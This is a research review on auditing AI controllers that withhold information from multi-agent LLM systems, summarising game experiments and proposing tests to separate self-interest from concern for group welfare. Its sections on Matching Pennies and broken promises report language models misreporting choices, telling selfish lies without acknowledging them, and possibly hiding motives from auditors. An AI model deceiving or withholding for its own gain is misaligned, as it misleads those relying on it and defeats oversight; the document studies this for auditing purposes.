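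The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A model that wins on a match can choose A and claim to have chosen B. A trusting opponent will then choose A to avoid a match, and lose. For comparison, Taylor and Bergen used Nihilism, in which both players score zero whatever they choose, and Stag Hunt, in which both can get their best result by cooperating. They ran each condition 144 times per model, varying the order of the options and payoffs in the prompt.

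Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism, and four did so more often in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Taylor and Bergen still found an effect of the payoffs in four models. With 144 runs per condition, the study could detect only fairly large shifts, so the other models may have responded slightly to the payoffs.

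These comparisons do not separate self-interest from concern for the other player. In Matching Pennies one player's win is the other's loss, and Nihilism removes both. The comparison with Stag Hunt also changes both players' payoffs, and a model could still benefit from deception in that game. Models announced the cooperative option but chose the safe one in 244 Stag Hunt trials, and did the reverse in only 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest the models may have been protecting themselves in case the partner did not cooperate.

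Changing the order of play gives clearer evidence about steering. When the other player chose before the model sent its message, the message could no longer affect the result, though the payoffs stayed the same. Eleven models misreported more often when the message could still influence the other player. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test with a guaranteed outcome. An auditor could tell a controller that the restricted agents have already decided and see whether it becomes more willing to share.

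Taylor and Bergen also reminded the models that lying is morally wrong, which significantly reduced misreporting in eight of them. GPT-4 Turbo stopped entirely, but Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often. In another experiment, they told the models what the other player knew, and Llama 3 70B misreported less in Matching Pennies. The earlier prompt had left the model to guess this, so an auditor should tell the controller what the restricted agents already know.

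Models that did better on two separate reasoning tests tended to change their behaviour more between some of these conditions. This is a correlation, and the stronger models may simply have followed the game's instructions better. The study also lacks the control that Gneezy used, a condition in which the model chooses between outcomes without communicating.

### Promises that a model did not make

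*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and classifies lies by their consequences for both the liar and the group. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played six games in groups of three to five. The prompt gave each model its own public announcement and those of the other players, then asked for its actual move. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same opportunities, and told each model to maximise its own payout.

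Shi and colleagues classify each broken promise by comparing the result with what would have happened had the model kept its word, assuming in both cases that everyone else keeps theirs. In one game, three agents fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. A model has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each, so keeping the promise would destroy the lake and leave everyone with nothing. If the model takes one fish instead, the lake survives and the model gains, which makes the lie win-win. If it takes none, it gains nothing but saves the lake for the others, which makes the lie altruistic. A selfish lie benefits the liar and harms the group, and a sabotaging lie helps neither.

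Across all games, the models acted differently from what they had announced in 56.6 percent of scenarios. When a win-win lie was available, they told it 72.9 percent of the time. The rate was 38.4 percent for selfish lies, 27.7 percent for altruistic lies and 19.3 percent for sabotaging lies. Selfish opportunities come mostly from two games, one about contributions to a shared fund and one about splitting a restaurant bill, while win-win opportunities come from other games. The rules and sums therefore differed along with the consequences for the group, so the gap between the win-win and selfish rates does not show whether the models lie less when a lie would hurt others.

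In the shared-fund game, each player starts with five tokens, and the experiment multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally. In a group of three, a player who keeps a promised token gains half a token, and the other two lose half a token each. A player can therefore gain by breaking a promise whenever the announced contribution is above zero, which is the case in 83 percent of scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B each told a selfish lie in 83 percent of scenarios, so they broke practically every promise they could gain by breaking. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from the same developer as Qwen3-235B, broke none for selfish gain in this game.

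It is less clear that the promise affected the model's choice. A model told to maximise its payout would contribute nothing in the shared-fund game even if nobody had announced anything. Hurkens and Kartik's objection applies here, because the experiment needed a version of each game without announcements to show how often the models would have made the same move. The difference between the rates with and without announcements would measure how much a promise restrains a model. Shi and colleagues report no such version. They also took the most common of five answers as the model's decision, which hides how many of the five differed.

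The categories describe a lie's consequences, which can differ from what the liar intended. In a game where at least one player must volunteer to prevent a large loss for the others, a model may announce that it will volunteer and then leave the task to someone else. If nobody else has offered, the lie harms everyone and counts as sabotage, though the model may only have been trying to avoid the loss it would take by volunteering. In the fishing game, group welfare depends only on whether the lake survives, a coarser measure than the audit's *W*.

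Shi and colleagues also asked whether the models recognised that they were breaking a promise. They used GPT-5.1 to score the reasoning given for 20,428 lies from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (reasoning about strategy or secrecy). About half scored 1. A score of 1 or 2 means that the model did not acknowledge any change of plan. Lies with these scores made up 89 percent of GPT-5-nano's lies but only 21 percent of Qwen3-235B's. They were a majority for four of the nine models, which is weaker than the abstract's claim that most models break promises without verbalised awareness.

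A model with a low score may also have noticed but not said so, since the prompt asked for brief reasoning. In one published example, Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded choice was to catch five. A controller's explanation may similarly omit or contradict its reason for withholding information, so an auditor would do better to compare its choices across payoffs than to look for an admission in its explanations.

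### Lying is not withholding

The experiments so far concern false statements or broken announcements, not withholding information. Taylor and Bergen's raters sorted messages into those that named A, those that named B and those that named neither. Only a message naming the wrong option could count as a misrepresentation, so a model that avoided the subject would have looked as honest as one that reported its choice correctly.

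People treat lying and withholding information differently. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) compared them in three experiments with 3,615 participants. A sender gained if the receiver believed that the state was Red. When it was actually Blue, the sender could either tell the truth or use the one form of deception available to them, which was a direct lie, a claim not to know, a partial truth or silence. The experiments could therefore compare how often people used each form without asking anyone to rank them.

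Senders deceived less often when they had to lie directly than when they could stay silent or tell a partial truth. They preferred evasion even though they expected direct lies to be, if anything, more persuasive, and receivers did believe lies more often. Alempaki and colleagues attribute the preference partly to a dislike of saying something false and partly to a concern about looking dishonest. When senders knew that receivers would learn what they had done, the difference between lying and silence shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though senders still used partial truths more than direct lies.

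Changing one payoff at a time works equally well for studying withholding, which also requires a direct choice between outcomes, but the rates measured for lying do not apply. For people, the term *r* evidently depends on whether the act is a lie or a silence, and Alempaki and colleagues' results suggest that estimates based on lies would understate how often people withhold. Whether language models share this asymmetry is a separate question, since training may have taught them to avoid false statements without teaching them when to volunteer true ones. A controller that never lies in an audit could still withhold information whenever it profits, so the auditor would have to give it the chance to stay silent to test for withholding.

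## A controller trained to raise group welfare by choosing what agents see

Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024), in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, built a controller that can withhold information but cannot lie. Heydari, one of its designers at Northeastern University, later described this learned governor. It sets how much each of twenty language-model agents learns about past behaviour, and it was rewarded in training for the points those agents earned.

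### The game and what the governor can show

The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. An agent always earns more in a single encounter by defecting, but the pair earns 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect.

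Chen and colleagues placed the agents in a random network where any two had a 25 percent chance of being partners, so each agent had about five. Each pair of partners played once per step for 20 steps, and an agent could cooperate with one partner while defecting against another. All the agents ran on Llama 3 70B. In the prompt, the researchers listed the payoffs without naming the game and told each agent to earn as many points as possible.

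At each step, the governor chooses one of four levels of information for each agent:

- nothing about the past;
- the last move by each player in the pair;
- the last moves, plus how often the agent and its partner have cooperated so far;
- the last moves, plus how often the agent and its neighbours (all the agents it plays with) have cooperated so far.

Chen and colleagues allowed the first level only at the first step, since agents would normally remember their latest encounter. Each of the other levels leaves something out. For example, an agent that sees how its neighbours behave as a group does not see its partner's individual record. Agents saw the words "rarely", "sometimes" and "often" instead of exact cooperation rates, because in early tests they reacted abruptly to thresholds such as 70 percent.

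The governor consists of two small neural networks: an actor that chooses the levels, and a critic that predicts how many points the agents will earn from then on. Training makes the actor's choices more likely when the agents earn more than the critic predicted, and less likely when they earn less.

### When withholding helped

Chen and colleagues first tested how a single agent reacts to different records, with 100 runs for each. An agent that saw only the last moves always cooperated if both players had just cooperated, and never did if only one had. After both had defected, it cooperated 49 percent of the time.

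Information about the neighbours could change these responses completely. If the neighbours rarely cooperated, the agent always defected, even when it and its partner had just cooperated. If the agent and its neighbours often cooperated, it always cooperated after a mutual defection.

These rates give a rough idea of what withholding is worth. Suppose two agents have just defected against each other and see only the last moves. Each then cooperates with probability 0.49, so the pair can expect a total of

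0.49² × 6 + 2 × 0.49 × 0.51 × 5 + 0.51² × 2 = 4.46 points

at the next step. If their neighbours rarely cooperate, showing the agents this fact makes both defect, for a total of 2. Withholding it therefore gains the pair about 2.5 points. If both agents and their neighbours often cooperate, showing them this makes both cooperate, for a total of 6, and withholding it costs the pair about 1.5 points. The group's gain from withholding, *W*, can therefore be positive or negative for the same kind of information.

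The trained governor's behaviour fits this calculation. Heydari reports that it sometimes showed only the last moves early in a round, and sometimes gave the two players in a pair different information. As cooperation spread, it relied mostly on neighbourhood information.

Chen and colleagues compared the governor with three fixed policies, each showing the same kind of information at every step after the first. They ran each policy for ten rounds, with a new random network each round. In the table, welfare is the total points a pair earns in one interaction, with a maximum of 6 when both cooperate.

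| Policy | Average cooperation | Cooperation at last step | Average welfare | Welfare at last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained governor | 88% | 100% | 5.59 | 6.00 |
| Last moves and neighbourhood rates | 76% | 88% | 5.16 | 5.58 |
| Last moves only | 62% | 80% | 4.64 | 5.28 |
| Last moves and individual rates | 11% | 4% | 2.51 | 2.16 |

Showing individual cooperation rates hurt group welfare the most. Chen and colleagues attribute this to long memories, which make agents less forgiving of a partner that has defected. Each agent cooperates about half the time at the first step, so many soon have a poor record. An agent that sees only the last moves has a reasonable chance of returning to cooperation after a mutual defection, but a poor long-run record is harder to overcome. Withholding the individual rates raised average welfare from 2.51 to 4.64.

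The governor's lead over the best fixed policy is less certain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ten rounds is a small sample, although they think more rounds are unlikely to change the main findings. Agents in the same round influence one another, so the thousands of interactions are not independent observations. The gap between 88 and 11 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but confirming the gap between 88 and 76 percent would take more rounds.

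The percentages come from the 2024 version of the study. The abstract of the 2026 version, *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, Journal of Mechanical Design), repeats the claim that the governor significantly improves cooperation over fixed policies, but gives no figures. Heydari's later account also reports an improvement without figures.

Heydari also points out that the fixed policies do not include the best predetermined schedule. A simple schedule might show only the last moves for five steps and then add neighbourhood rates, regardless of what the agents did. If this worked as well as the governor, the governor's responses to the agents' behaviour would add nothing.

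The results may also depend on the prompt. At first, Llama 3 70B defected every time when it had no history to read. Chen and colleagues added a sentence asking it to act as if it were taking part, which raised cooperation to about 50 percent. They kept the sentence because that rate seemed closer to human behaviour. The results also come from only one game, the prisoner's dilemma. The same group studied six games in 2026.

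### One reward for two possible motives

The governor has no payoff in the game, so group welfare in the audit is the sum of the agents' points. The governor's reward is the same sum, except for a small discount that makes points at the last step count for 83 percent as much as points at the first.

In the audit's choice model, the governor's own gain from withholding, *P*, therefore always equals *W*. The sum *aP + bW + r* becomes (*a + b*)*P + r*, so *a* and *b* affect the governor's choices only through their total. A purely self-interested governor would behave exactly like a purely welfare-serving one, however many rounds the auditor watched.

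The governor's behaviour also fits a third goal, cooperation for its own sake. If *c* is the cooperation rate and *m* is the share of interactions in which only one player cooperates, welfare in this game is 2 + 4*c* + *m*. At the governor's 88 percent cooperation rate, the first two terms give 5.52 of its 5.59 points. An auditor would need a game in which cooperation lowers welfare to tell which of the two a controller favours.

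Chen and colleagues varied what the agents saw and measured how the agents' welfare changed, which gives an auditor realistic values for *W*. They did not vary the governor's reward or the agents' payoffs, so they ran neither the own-stake test nor the welfare test.

### A bonus for withholding

An own-stake test could use the difference between two of the fixed policies. Average welfare is 4.64 when agents see only the last moves and 5.16 when they also see neighbourhood rates, so withholding the rates lowers welfare by 0.52 points per interaction. Suppose a controller must choose one of these two policies for a whole round. It still earns the agents' summed points, but the auditor adds a bonus of *B* points per interaction if it withholds the rates.

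The group's gain from withholding is *W* = −0.52, whatever the bonus. The controller's own gain is *P* = *B* − 0.52, because it receives the bonus but shares the agents' loss. With no habit or instruction that favours either policy (*r* = 0), the controller is indifferent when

*a*(*B* − 0.52) − 0.52*b* = 0, or *B* = 0.52 × (1 + *b*/*a*).

A purely self-interested controller therefore switches to withholding when the bonus exceeds 0.52. A mixed controller that gives equal weight to both payoffs switches at 1.04, because the bonus has to make up for the group's loss as well as its own. A purely welfare-serving controller doesn't switch at any bonus. The choice model predicts these frequencies of withholding:

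| Bonus per interaction | Self-interested (a = 1, b = 0) | Mixed (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | Welfare-serving (a = 0, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 0.52 | 50% | 44% | 37% |
| 1.04 | 63% | 50% | 37% |
| 2.08 | 83% | 63% | 37% |

The three controllers are indistinguishable under the original reward (first row) but diverge as the bonus grows. The change is gradual because the table gives payoffs in points per interaction. A round contains about 950 interactions, so withholding lowers the group's total payoff by about 490 points. If the same coefficients applied to these totals, each controller that responds to the bonus would switch far more abruptly, but at the same bonus per interaction.

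The auditor could also stop rewarding the controller for the agents' points and offer it only the bonus. The controller's gain from withholding would then be *B*, and each switching point would fall by 0.52. A self-interested controller would withhold for any positive bonus, while the mixed controller would switch at a bonus of 0.52. This version is easier to interpret because the group's loss no longer reduces the controller's reward.

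A single switching point can be misleading if the controller has a habit of disclosing. Under the original reward plus the bonus, a self-interested controller with *r* = −0.52 would switch at 1.04, just like the mixed controller. The auditor could tell them apart with another pair of policies from the study. The group earns 2.13 fewer points per interaction when agents see individual cooperation rates instead of only the last moves, and the auditor could offer a bonus for showing the rates. The mixed controller would switch only when the bonus reached 4.26, while the self-interested one would switch at 1.61 because its habit of disclosing now favours the same policy as the bonus.

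An auditor cannot test every possible bonus, so a controller that refuses every bonus tested has shown only that its exchange rate is low. Suppose it still usually discloses when the bonus for withholding is 5.72 points per interaction. With *r* = 0, *a*/*b* is then below 0.52 / (5.72 − 0.52), or 0.1. The controller would accept a group loss of at most a tenth of a point for each point it gains.

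The test also depends on the accuracy of the 0.52 figure, which comes from only ten rounds per policy. If the true loss were 0.30, a controller that gave its own payoff and the group's equal weight would switch at 0.60. An auditor who assumed a loss of 0.52 would conclude that it gave the group's payoff only about 15 percent as much weight as its own.

Restricting the controller to two policies keeps the arithmetic simple. A controller that could choose at every step would probably change more gradually as the bonus grew. It would first withhold information where doing so harmed the group little or even helped it, such as in neighbourhoods that rarely cooperated, and would withhold it in cooperative neighbourhoods only for a larger bonus.

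### A trained policy that never sees its reward

The bonus test would not work on the governor that Chen and colleagues trained, because it is a frozen policy of the kind that Kenton and colleagues describe. Heydari explains that Chen and colleagues finished training the policy before applying it to whatever situation the agents were in. The governor has no input through which an auditor could offer it a bonus, and the payoffs never varied in training, so it would look like a fixed rule, with *a* and *b* both at zero. That result would be misleading, because training shaped every disclosure to earn the agents more points.

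Retraining the governor with the bonus would make it respond to the bonus, but that result is almost certain in advance. Reinforcement learning favours choices that bring more reward, so if the training succeeds, the new governor will withhold the neighbourhood rates once the bonus exceeds 0.52. Any governor trained this way would appear self-interested, even if its developers had chosen the original reward purely to help the agents.

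If the auditor continued training the existing governor instead of starting again, the governor might keep disclosing for a while after the bonus gave withholding a higher reward. This would not show concern for the group, because the governor might not have learned about the bonus yet. The auditor would have to keep training it until its behaviour settled, and compare it with a governor trained from scratch.

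Retraining could still help check the audit itself. An auditor could train three governors with known objectives, one rewarded with its own pay, one with the agents' points and one with half of each. The bonus would vary during training and be included in the governors' inputs, so the trained policies could respond to it. The own-stake test should then find a switching point near 0.52 for the first governor, none for the second and one near 1.04 for the third. If it did not, it could not be trusted on a controller whose objective was unknown.

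To learn about a controller's existing priorities, the auditor could replace the governor with a language model and describe the history, the disclosure options and their consequences in its prompt. The prompt could state, for example, that withholding the neighbourhood rates loses the agents 0.52 points per interaction and gains the controller 1. Because the auditor would not have set *a* and *b* through a reward, the model's choices could reveal priorities the auditor did not already know. Stating the loss also means the test doesn't depend on the controller estimating it correctly. The findings would apply only to that language model and prompt, not to the governor it replaced.

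### Replaying recorded histories

The welfare test is also hard to interpret because changing the other agents' payoffs may change their behavior. If an auditor raised the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 4, the agents would read the new payoff in the prompt and probably cooperate more. The controller would then see more cooperative histories, and might change what it disclosed for that reason alone.

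Suppose a controller ignores payoffs. It shows neighbourhood rates 80 percent of the time when the neighbours often cooperate and 20 percent of the time when they don't. If half of the neighbourhoods are cooperative, it shows the rates 50 percent of the time. If the higher payoff makes three quarters of them cooperative, the figure rises to 65 percent. An auditor with 170 runs per condition would probably detect the change, and could mistake it for concern about the group's payoff.

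The own-stake test has the same problem once a round is under way. A bonus for the controller doesn't directly affect the agents, but if it leads the controller to withhold more at the third step, the agents may behave differently at the fourth. By the end of the round, controllers with different bonuses may be responding to very different histories.

Replaying recorded histories solves both problems. The auditor runs the system with ordinary payoffs and saves everything the controller sees before each decision. The auditor then shows the controller each saved history several times, changing only the stated value of *P* or *W*, and records each choice without passing it on to the agents. Because the history is identical each time, any consistent difference between the choices must come from the stakes.

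The recordings should include early and late steps, and neighbourhoods with high and low cooperation, because a controller may respond to the stakes in only some of these cases. They should also come from many separate rounds, because successive steps in a round look very similar.

The history also has to be believable under the new payoffs. If the prompt describes large past rewards for cooperation, a record full of defections may make the controller suspect a test. The auditor could instead tell the controller that the payoffs will change from the next step, or that the agents' points will count double when the round ends and the agents do not know this. With the doubling, the agents would have no new reason to behave differently, but withholding the neighbourhood rates would reduce their payoff by 1.04 instead of 0.52. The controller's own payoff would have to stay the same.

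A replay shows only how the stakes affect a decision. To measure how the decision affects the agents, the auditor can restart them many times from a saved point in the round and let them play on, showing them the neighbourhood rates in some runs but not others. The average difference in their total points between the two sets of runs is *W* for that decision.

Testing agents one reaction at a time would take less work but be less reliable. If every pair began with an even chance of cooperation and followed the rates that Chen and colleagues measured for agents shown only the last moves, cooperation would average about 80 percent and reach 97 percent by the last step. In the actual rounds, it averaged 62 percent and reached 80 percent by the last step.

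Live rounds also capture effects that build up over time. Heydari describes a loop in which disclosure affects how agents behave, their behaviour becomes part of the record, and the new record changes the effect of the next disclosure. He argues that a fair comparison of policies must therefore let each one create its own history. The 0.52 figure meets this requirement because each fixed policy ran from the first step to the last. It may still differ greatly from the loss caused by withholding the neighbourhood rates once, from one agent, partway through a round.

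## Games and markets in which more information helps or harms the group

To set up the welfare test, an auditor has to know when withholding information helps a group and when it hurts. Economic theory shows that either can happen, but it mostly assumes that agents reason correctly, and language models often don't. Two studies from 2026 measured the effect directly, one in simple games and one in markets. The experimenters decided what the agents saw, so neither study tested a controller's motive, but the results indicate what a controller serving the group would have chosen.

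### Adding observation links in six games

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents play six games for 20 rounds each. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. By default, an agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as the group's total contribution. The experimenters then added observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices but not its payoffs. Each agent can watch nine others, so there are at most 90 links. The main experiment tested seven different numbers of links between 0 and 90, placed at random, with 12 runs for each number. Further runs tested the arrangement and timing of links, bringing the total to 1,080 runs.

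The games were:

- **Exploration:** each agent takes a safe 10 points, or pays 8 to try an option of unknown value that is in fact worth 24.
- **Sum guessing:** each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the group tries to hit a hidden total.
- **Stag hunt:** hunting hare always pays 12, while hunting stag pays 20 if all ten agents do it and nothing otherwise.
- **Public goods:** each agent contributes up to 20 tokens to a pool, which the game multiplies by five and divides equally.
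- **Threshold public goods:** contributions earn nothing until they total 800, after which the group shares 400 points every round.
- **Crowded bar:** going out pays 10 if fewer than seven agents go and loses 2 if more do, while staying home pays 1.

In the table, welfare is the group's total over the 20 rounds, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. Welfare is negative in sum guessing because it measures how far the group missed. The last column compares every run that had all the links with every run that had none, and is derived from an effect size in the study.

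| Game | Welfare, no links | Welfare, 90 links | Rank correlation of welfare with links | Pairs in which 90 links did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 | 100% |
| Sum guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 | 72% |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 | 42% |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 | 8% |
| Threshold public goods | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 | 11% |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 125 | −0.54 | 19% |

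In the public-goods game, the group earned the most with no added information. Each contributed token returns half a token to its owner but five to the group, so the group earns 1,000 points a round if everyone contributes everything and 200 if nobody contributes. The welfare figures imply that agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens on average without links, and about 6 with all 90 links. Even without links, agents learned the size of the pool, so they could work out the others' average contribution. The links added only who had given what, but this lowered contributions by more than half.

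Five of the six correlations are statistically significant. The exception is the stag hunt, where average welfare was higher with all the links, although runs with them usually did slightly worse. A few very bad runs without links could explain this. The threshold game's correlation has a p-value of 0.029, which would not be significant after a strict correction for six tests.

Ilami and Heydari classed the first three games as ones where behaviour that appeals to individuals broadly serves the group, and the last three as ones where it doesn't. The correlations are positive in all of the first three games and negative in all of the last three. Chance would separate the two sets this neatly one time in 20, which is the strongest evidence that comparing three games with three can give. The experimenters also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs until information could make a difference, so the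 six games cannot show how often disclosure does harm in general.

### Why seeing others changes the total

Ilami and Heydari attribute the pattern to what they call behavioural coupling. An agent that can see the others' choices tends to copy them, so disclosure spreads whatever behaviour is most common. This helps the group adopt a useful behaviour faster when most agents already follow it, but it also spreads free-riding when most agents free-ride. In their simplified equation, an agent's next choice is a weighted average of its own last choice, the average choice of the agents it observes, and a target indicated by the game's feedback.

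Ilami and Heydari tested the copying directly by comparing an agent's response to agents it could see with its response to those it couldn't. In the public-goods game, when observed agents had contributed one token more on average, the agent's next contribution was 0.38 tokens higher, other things equal. The figures for the stag hunt and sum guessing were 0.66 and 0.49. In the bar game, agents moved slightly away from what observed agents had done, as expected when crowds are bad, but they moved away more strongly from what unseen agents had done. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to the attendance figure that everyone received, but the result makes the bar game the weakest support for their account.

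Copying alone also can't explain the fall in contributions. Suppose five agents contribute 20 tokens each and five contribute nothing. If everyone moves partway toward the average of the others, the generous agents' contributions fall by as much as the others' rise, and the total remains 100. The equation therefore predicts the same total contribution in each round with all 90 links as with none. For disclosure to lower the total, agents must follow low contributors more readily than high ones, or seeing free-riders must change what they aim for. Another model might respond differently. Ilami and Heydari accept this, and say that the game's label does not determine which behaviour spreads.

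A controller also can't tell whether links help the group just by counting them. In the threshold game, average welfare fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, rose to 3,572 with 70, and fell to 2,793 with 90. The arrangement of links matters too. With 40 links in the public-goods game, welfare was 8,870 when a few well-connected agents formed a hub, but 6,189 when the links formed two tight clusters joined by a bridge. An auditor should therefore let the controller choose between two specific disclosure policies and measure the group's welfare under each.

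### Markets with coarse and exact information

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, copies of one model traded with each other, each prompted to maximise its own gain. They compared three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, an agent knew only its own values. The coarse level added limited information, such as which goods the other agent preferred, and the full level added the other agent's exact values.

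In one of the trading markets, knowing exact values can harm the group. Agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values X at 45 and Y at 55, while B values X at 95 and Y at 5. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 30 and B gains 270, for a total of 300, the most this market allows. If A instead gives one X for three Y, A gains 120 and B gains 80, and the total falls to 200. If A knows only that B prefers X, it can't tell whether B would accept the second trade, but with the exact values it can calculate that B still gains.

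Erdogan and colleagues use two scores to separate finding a good deal from completing it. In trade, realised performance is the total gain from the final outcome divided by the largest possible gain. Candidate quality is the same score for the best proposal, made at any point, that leaves neither side worse off. If B proposes the equal swap and A persuades B to accept one X for three Y, candidate quality is 100 percent and realised performance is 67 percent. The 33-point gap is value that the agents found but did not realise.

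The auctions have three buyers and three sellers, who each submit one price without seeing the others'. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, until a bid is below the asking price. Candidate quality is the gain these pairs would produce if every profitable pair traded, regardless of the prices submitted.

The table gives realised performance for some of the models, and the last column shows the group's gain if the experimenters withhold the exact values.

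| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full | Gain from withholding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% | +6.9 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% | +8.8 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% | −10.1 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% | −13.5 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% | +1.6 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% | +7.9 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% | +30.5 |
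| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% | +35.3 |

In trade, full disclosure of exact values hurt some models and helped others. GPT-6 Sol already found nearly the best trades from rankings alone, so exact values mostly helped it bargain for a larger share. In markets where B had more room to bargain this way, full disclosure raised B's gain by 11.1 points and lowered A's by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had more to learn from exact values, so its proposals improved and both sides gained. GPT-6 Luna also made more hard demands under full disclosure but still achieved higher total gains, so hard bargaining doesn't fully explain the results.

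Results were more uniform in the auctions, where full disclosure lowered total gains for all but one of the ten models, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Candidate quality stayed above 99 percent, so the auction was still pairing the right buyers and sellers. But sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, and many profitable pairs failed to trade. For example, a buyer who values the item at 80 and a seller whose cost is 40 could share a gain of 40, but if the buyer bids 45 and the seller asks 75, they don't trade and neither gains anything.

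A controller that withholds exact values from the traders can still use them itself. In a further experiment, Erdogan and colleagues added a mediator, another copy of the same model, to propose trades that maximised total gains. With exact values, the mediator came close to the best possible result in markets where traders negotiating directly did better with rankings alone. The mediator did not decide what the traders knew, so the experiment does not show how it would have made that decision.

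### A total can hide a lopsided split

In the third setting, a buyer and a seller bargain over one item. The total gain is the same at any price they agree on, so Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly the two sides shared it. If one side receives a share s, the score is 4s(1 − s), which is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side takes everything. The score is also 0 if they don't agree on a price.

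With six messages, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80 to 100 percent. Every negotiation then produced its full gain, so group welfare, the sum of the parties' gains, reached its maximum. But the gains were divided much less evenly. The average balance score among agreements fell from 0.89, which corresponds to a split of about two to one, to 0.17, or about 96 to 4. A controller that maximised the total would disclose the values, while one that also cared about fairness might withhold them. An auditor who measured only the total would wrongly count the second controller's restraint as harm to the group. The welfare test is safer in settings where the same choice improves both the total and the balance.

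### The reversal test

With these measurements, an auditor can run the welfare test without inventing a payoff for the agents. The controller faces the same two disclosure options in two settings, one where withholding helps the agents and one where it hurts them, and receives the same payment whatever it chooses. A controller that serves the group should withhold more often in the first setting, while one that pursues only its own payment has no reason to change. The test applies an idea from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

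Two trading settings with GPT-5.1 make a suitable pair. When two copies of the model trade two kinds of goods, withholding exact values raises their gains by 8.8 points, as the table shows. With ten kinds of goods, a good trade is much harder to find, and Erdogan and colleagues found that sharing exact values raised realised gains from 63.8 to 80.4 percent. Withholding them in that setting would lower the group's gains by 16.6 points.

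Measured in tens of points, *W* is +0.88 in the first setting and −1.66 in the second. Because the payment is flat, *P* is zero, and the log-odds of withholding are *bW* + *r*. The model predicts these frequencies of withholding:

| Controller | Two goods | Ten goods |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare-serving (b = 1, r = 0) | 71% | 16% |
| Welfare-serving with a habit of withholding (b = 1, r = 2) | 95% | 58% |
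| Indifferent to the group (b = 0, r = 0) | 50% | 50% |

The controller with a habit of withholding withholds more often than not in both settings, but its concern for the group is still visible in the difference between them. For both welfare-serving controllers, the log-odds fall by 2.54 between the settings, and dividing by the change in *W*, also 2.54, gives *b* = 1. Because the habit cancels out, an auditor should estimate *b* from the shift and not require the controller to switch its usual choice. The third row could describe either a self-interested controller or a fixed rule, and only the own-stake test can distinguish them.

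An auditor would have to convert the percentages to points, because the possible gains are larger in a market with ten goods. Changing the game also changes things other than *W*. The prompt for ten goods is longer, and a controller might share more in any complicated task. Its habit *r* would then differ between the settings, and the difference would look like concern for the group.

The auditor can avoid this by changing the agents instead of the game. In the two-good market, two copies of GPT-6 Sol gain 6.9 points when exact values are withheld, while two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 lose 13.5 points. The controller could govern one pair in some runs and the other pair in the rest, with the same market and options. It would see how each pair had performed in earlier trials with and without the exact values. To keep the models' names from influencing the controller, the auditor could call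 the pairs "group 1" and "group 2" and swap the labels between runs.

A controller might also follow a rule of thumb, such as sharing information in coordination games and withholding it wherever agents can free-ride. It would then switch between sharing and withholding as expected, without considering the agents' welfare. To detect this rule, the auditor needs a game in which agents can free-ride but disclosure still helps the group.

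### The benchmark depends on the agents

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, may have found a game in which more information helps the group. Groups of ten agents, running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played a public-goods game for ten rounds. Some groups saw only the average contribution, while others saw each agent's contribution, which is close to the difference between no links and 90. In the baseline case of the statistical analysis, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round, and showing individual contributions roughly cancelled the decline. Ilami and Heydari found the opposite effect with Qwen2.5-7B. However, Hu and colleagues also multiplied the pool by three instead of five and let wealth build up, so the choice of model may not fully explain the different results. Either way, a controller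 that took its benchmark from one study could harm the agents in the other.

Results from human groups are no more reliable as a guide to how extra information affects groups of AI agents. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people with language models in a sum-guessing game. After each round, groups learned either only the direction of their error or both its direction and size. Groups of two or three people needed 9.3 rounds on average with the direction alone and 4.3 when they also knew the size. Groups of Llama 3.3 agents answering without step-by-step reasoning needed 9.0 rounds with the direction alone and 11.3 with both, so the extra information seems to have hurt them. The models tended to overcorrect, and the group's total swung back and forth around the target.

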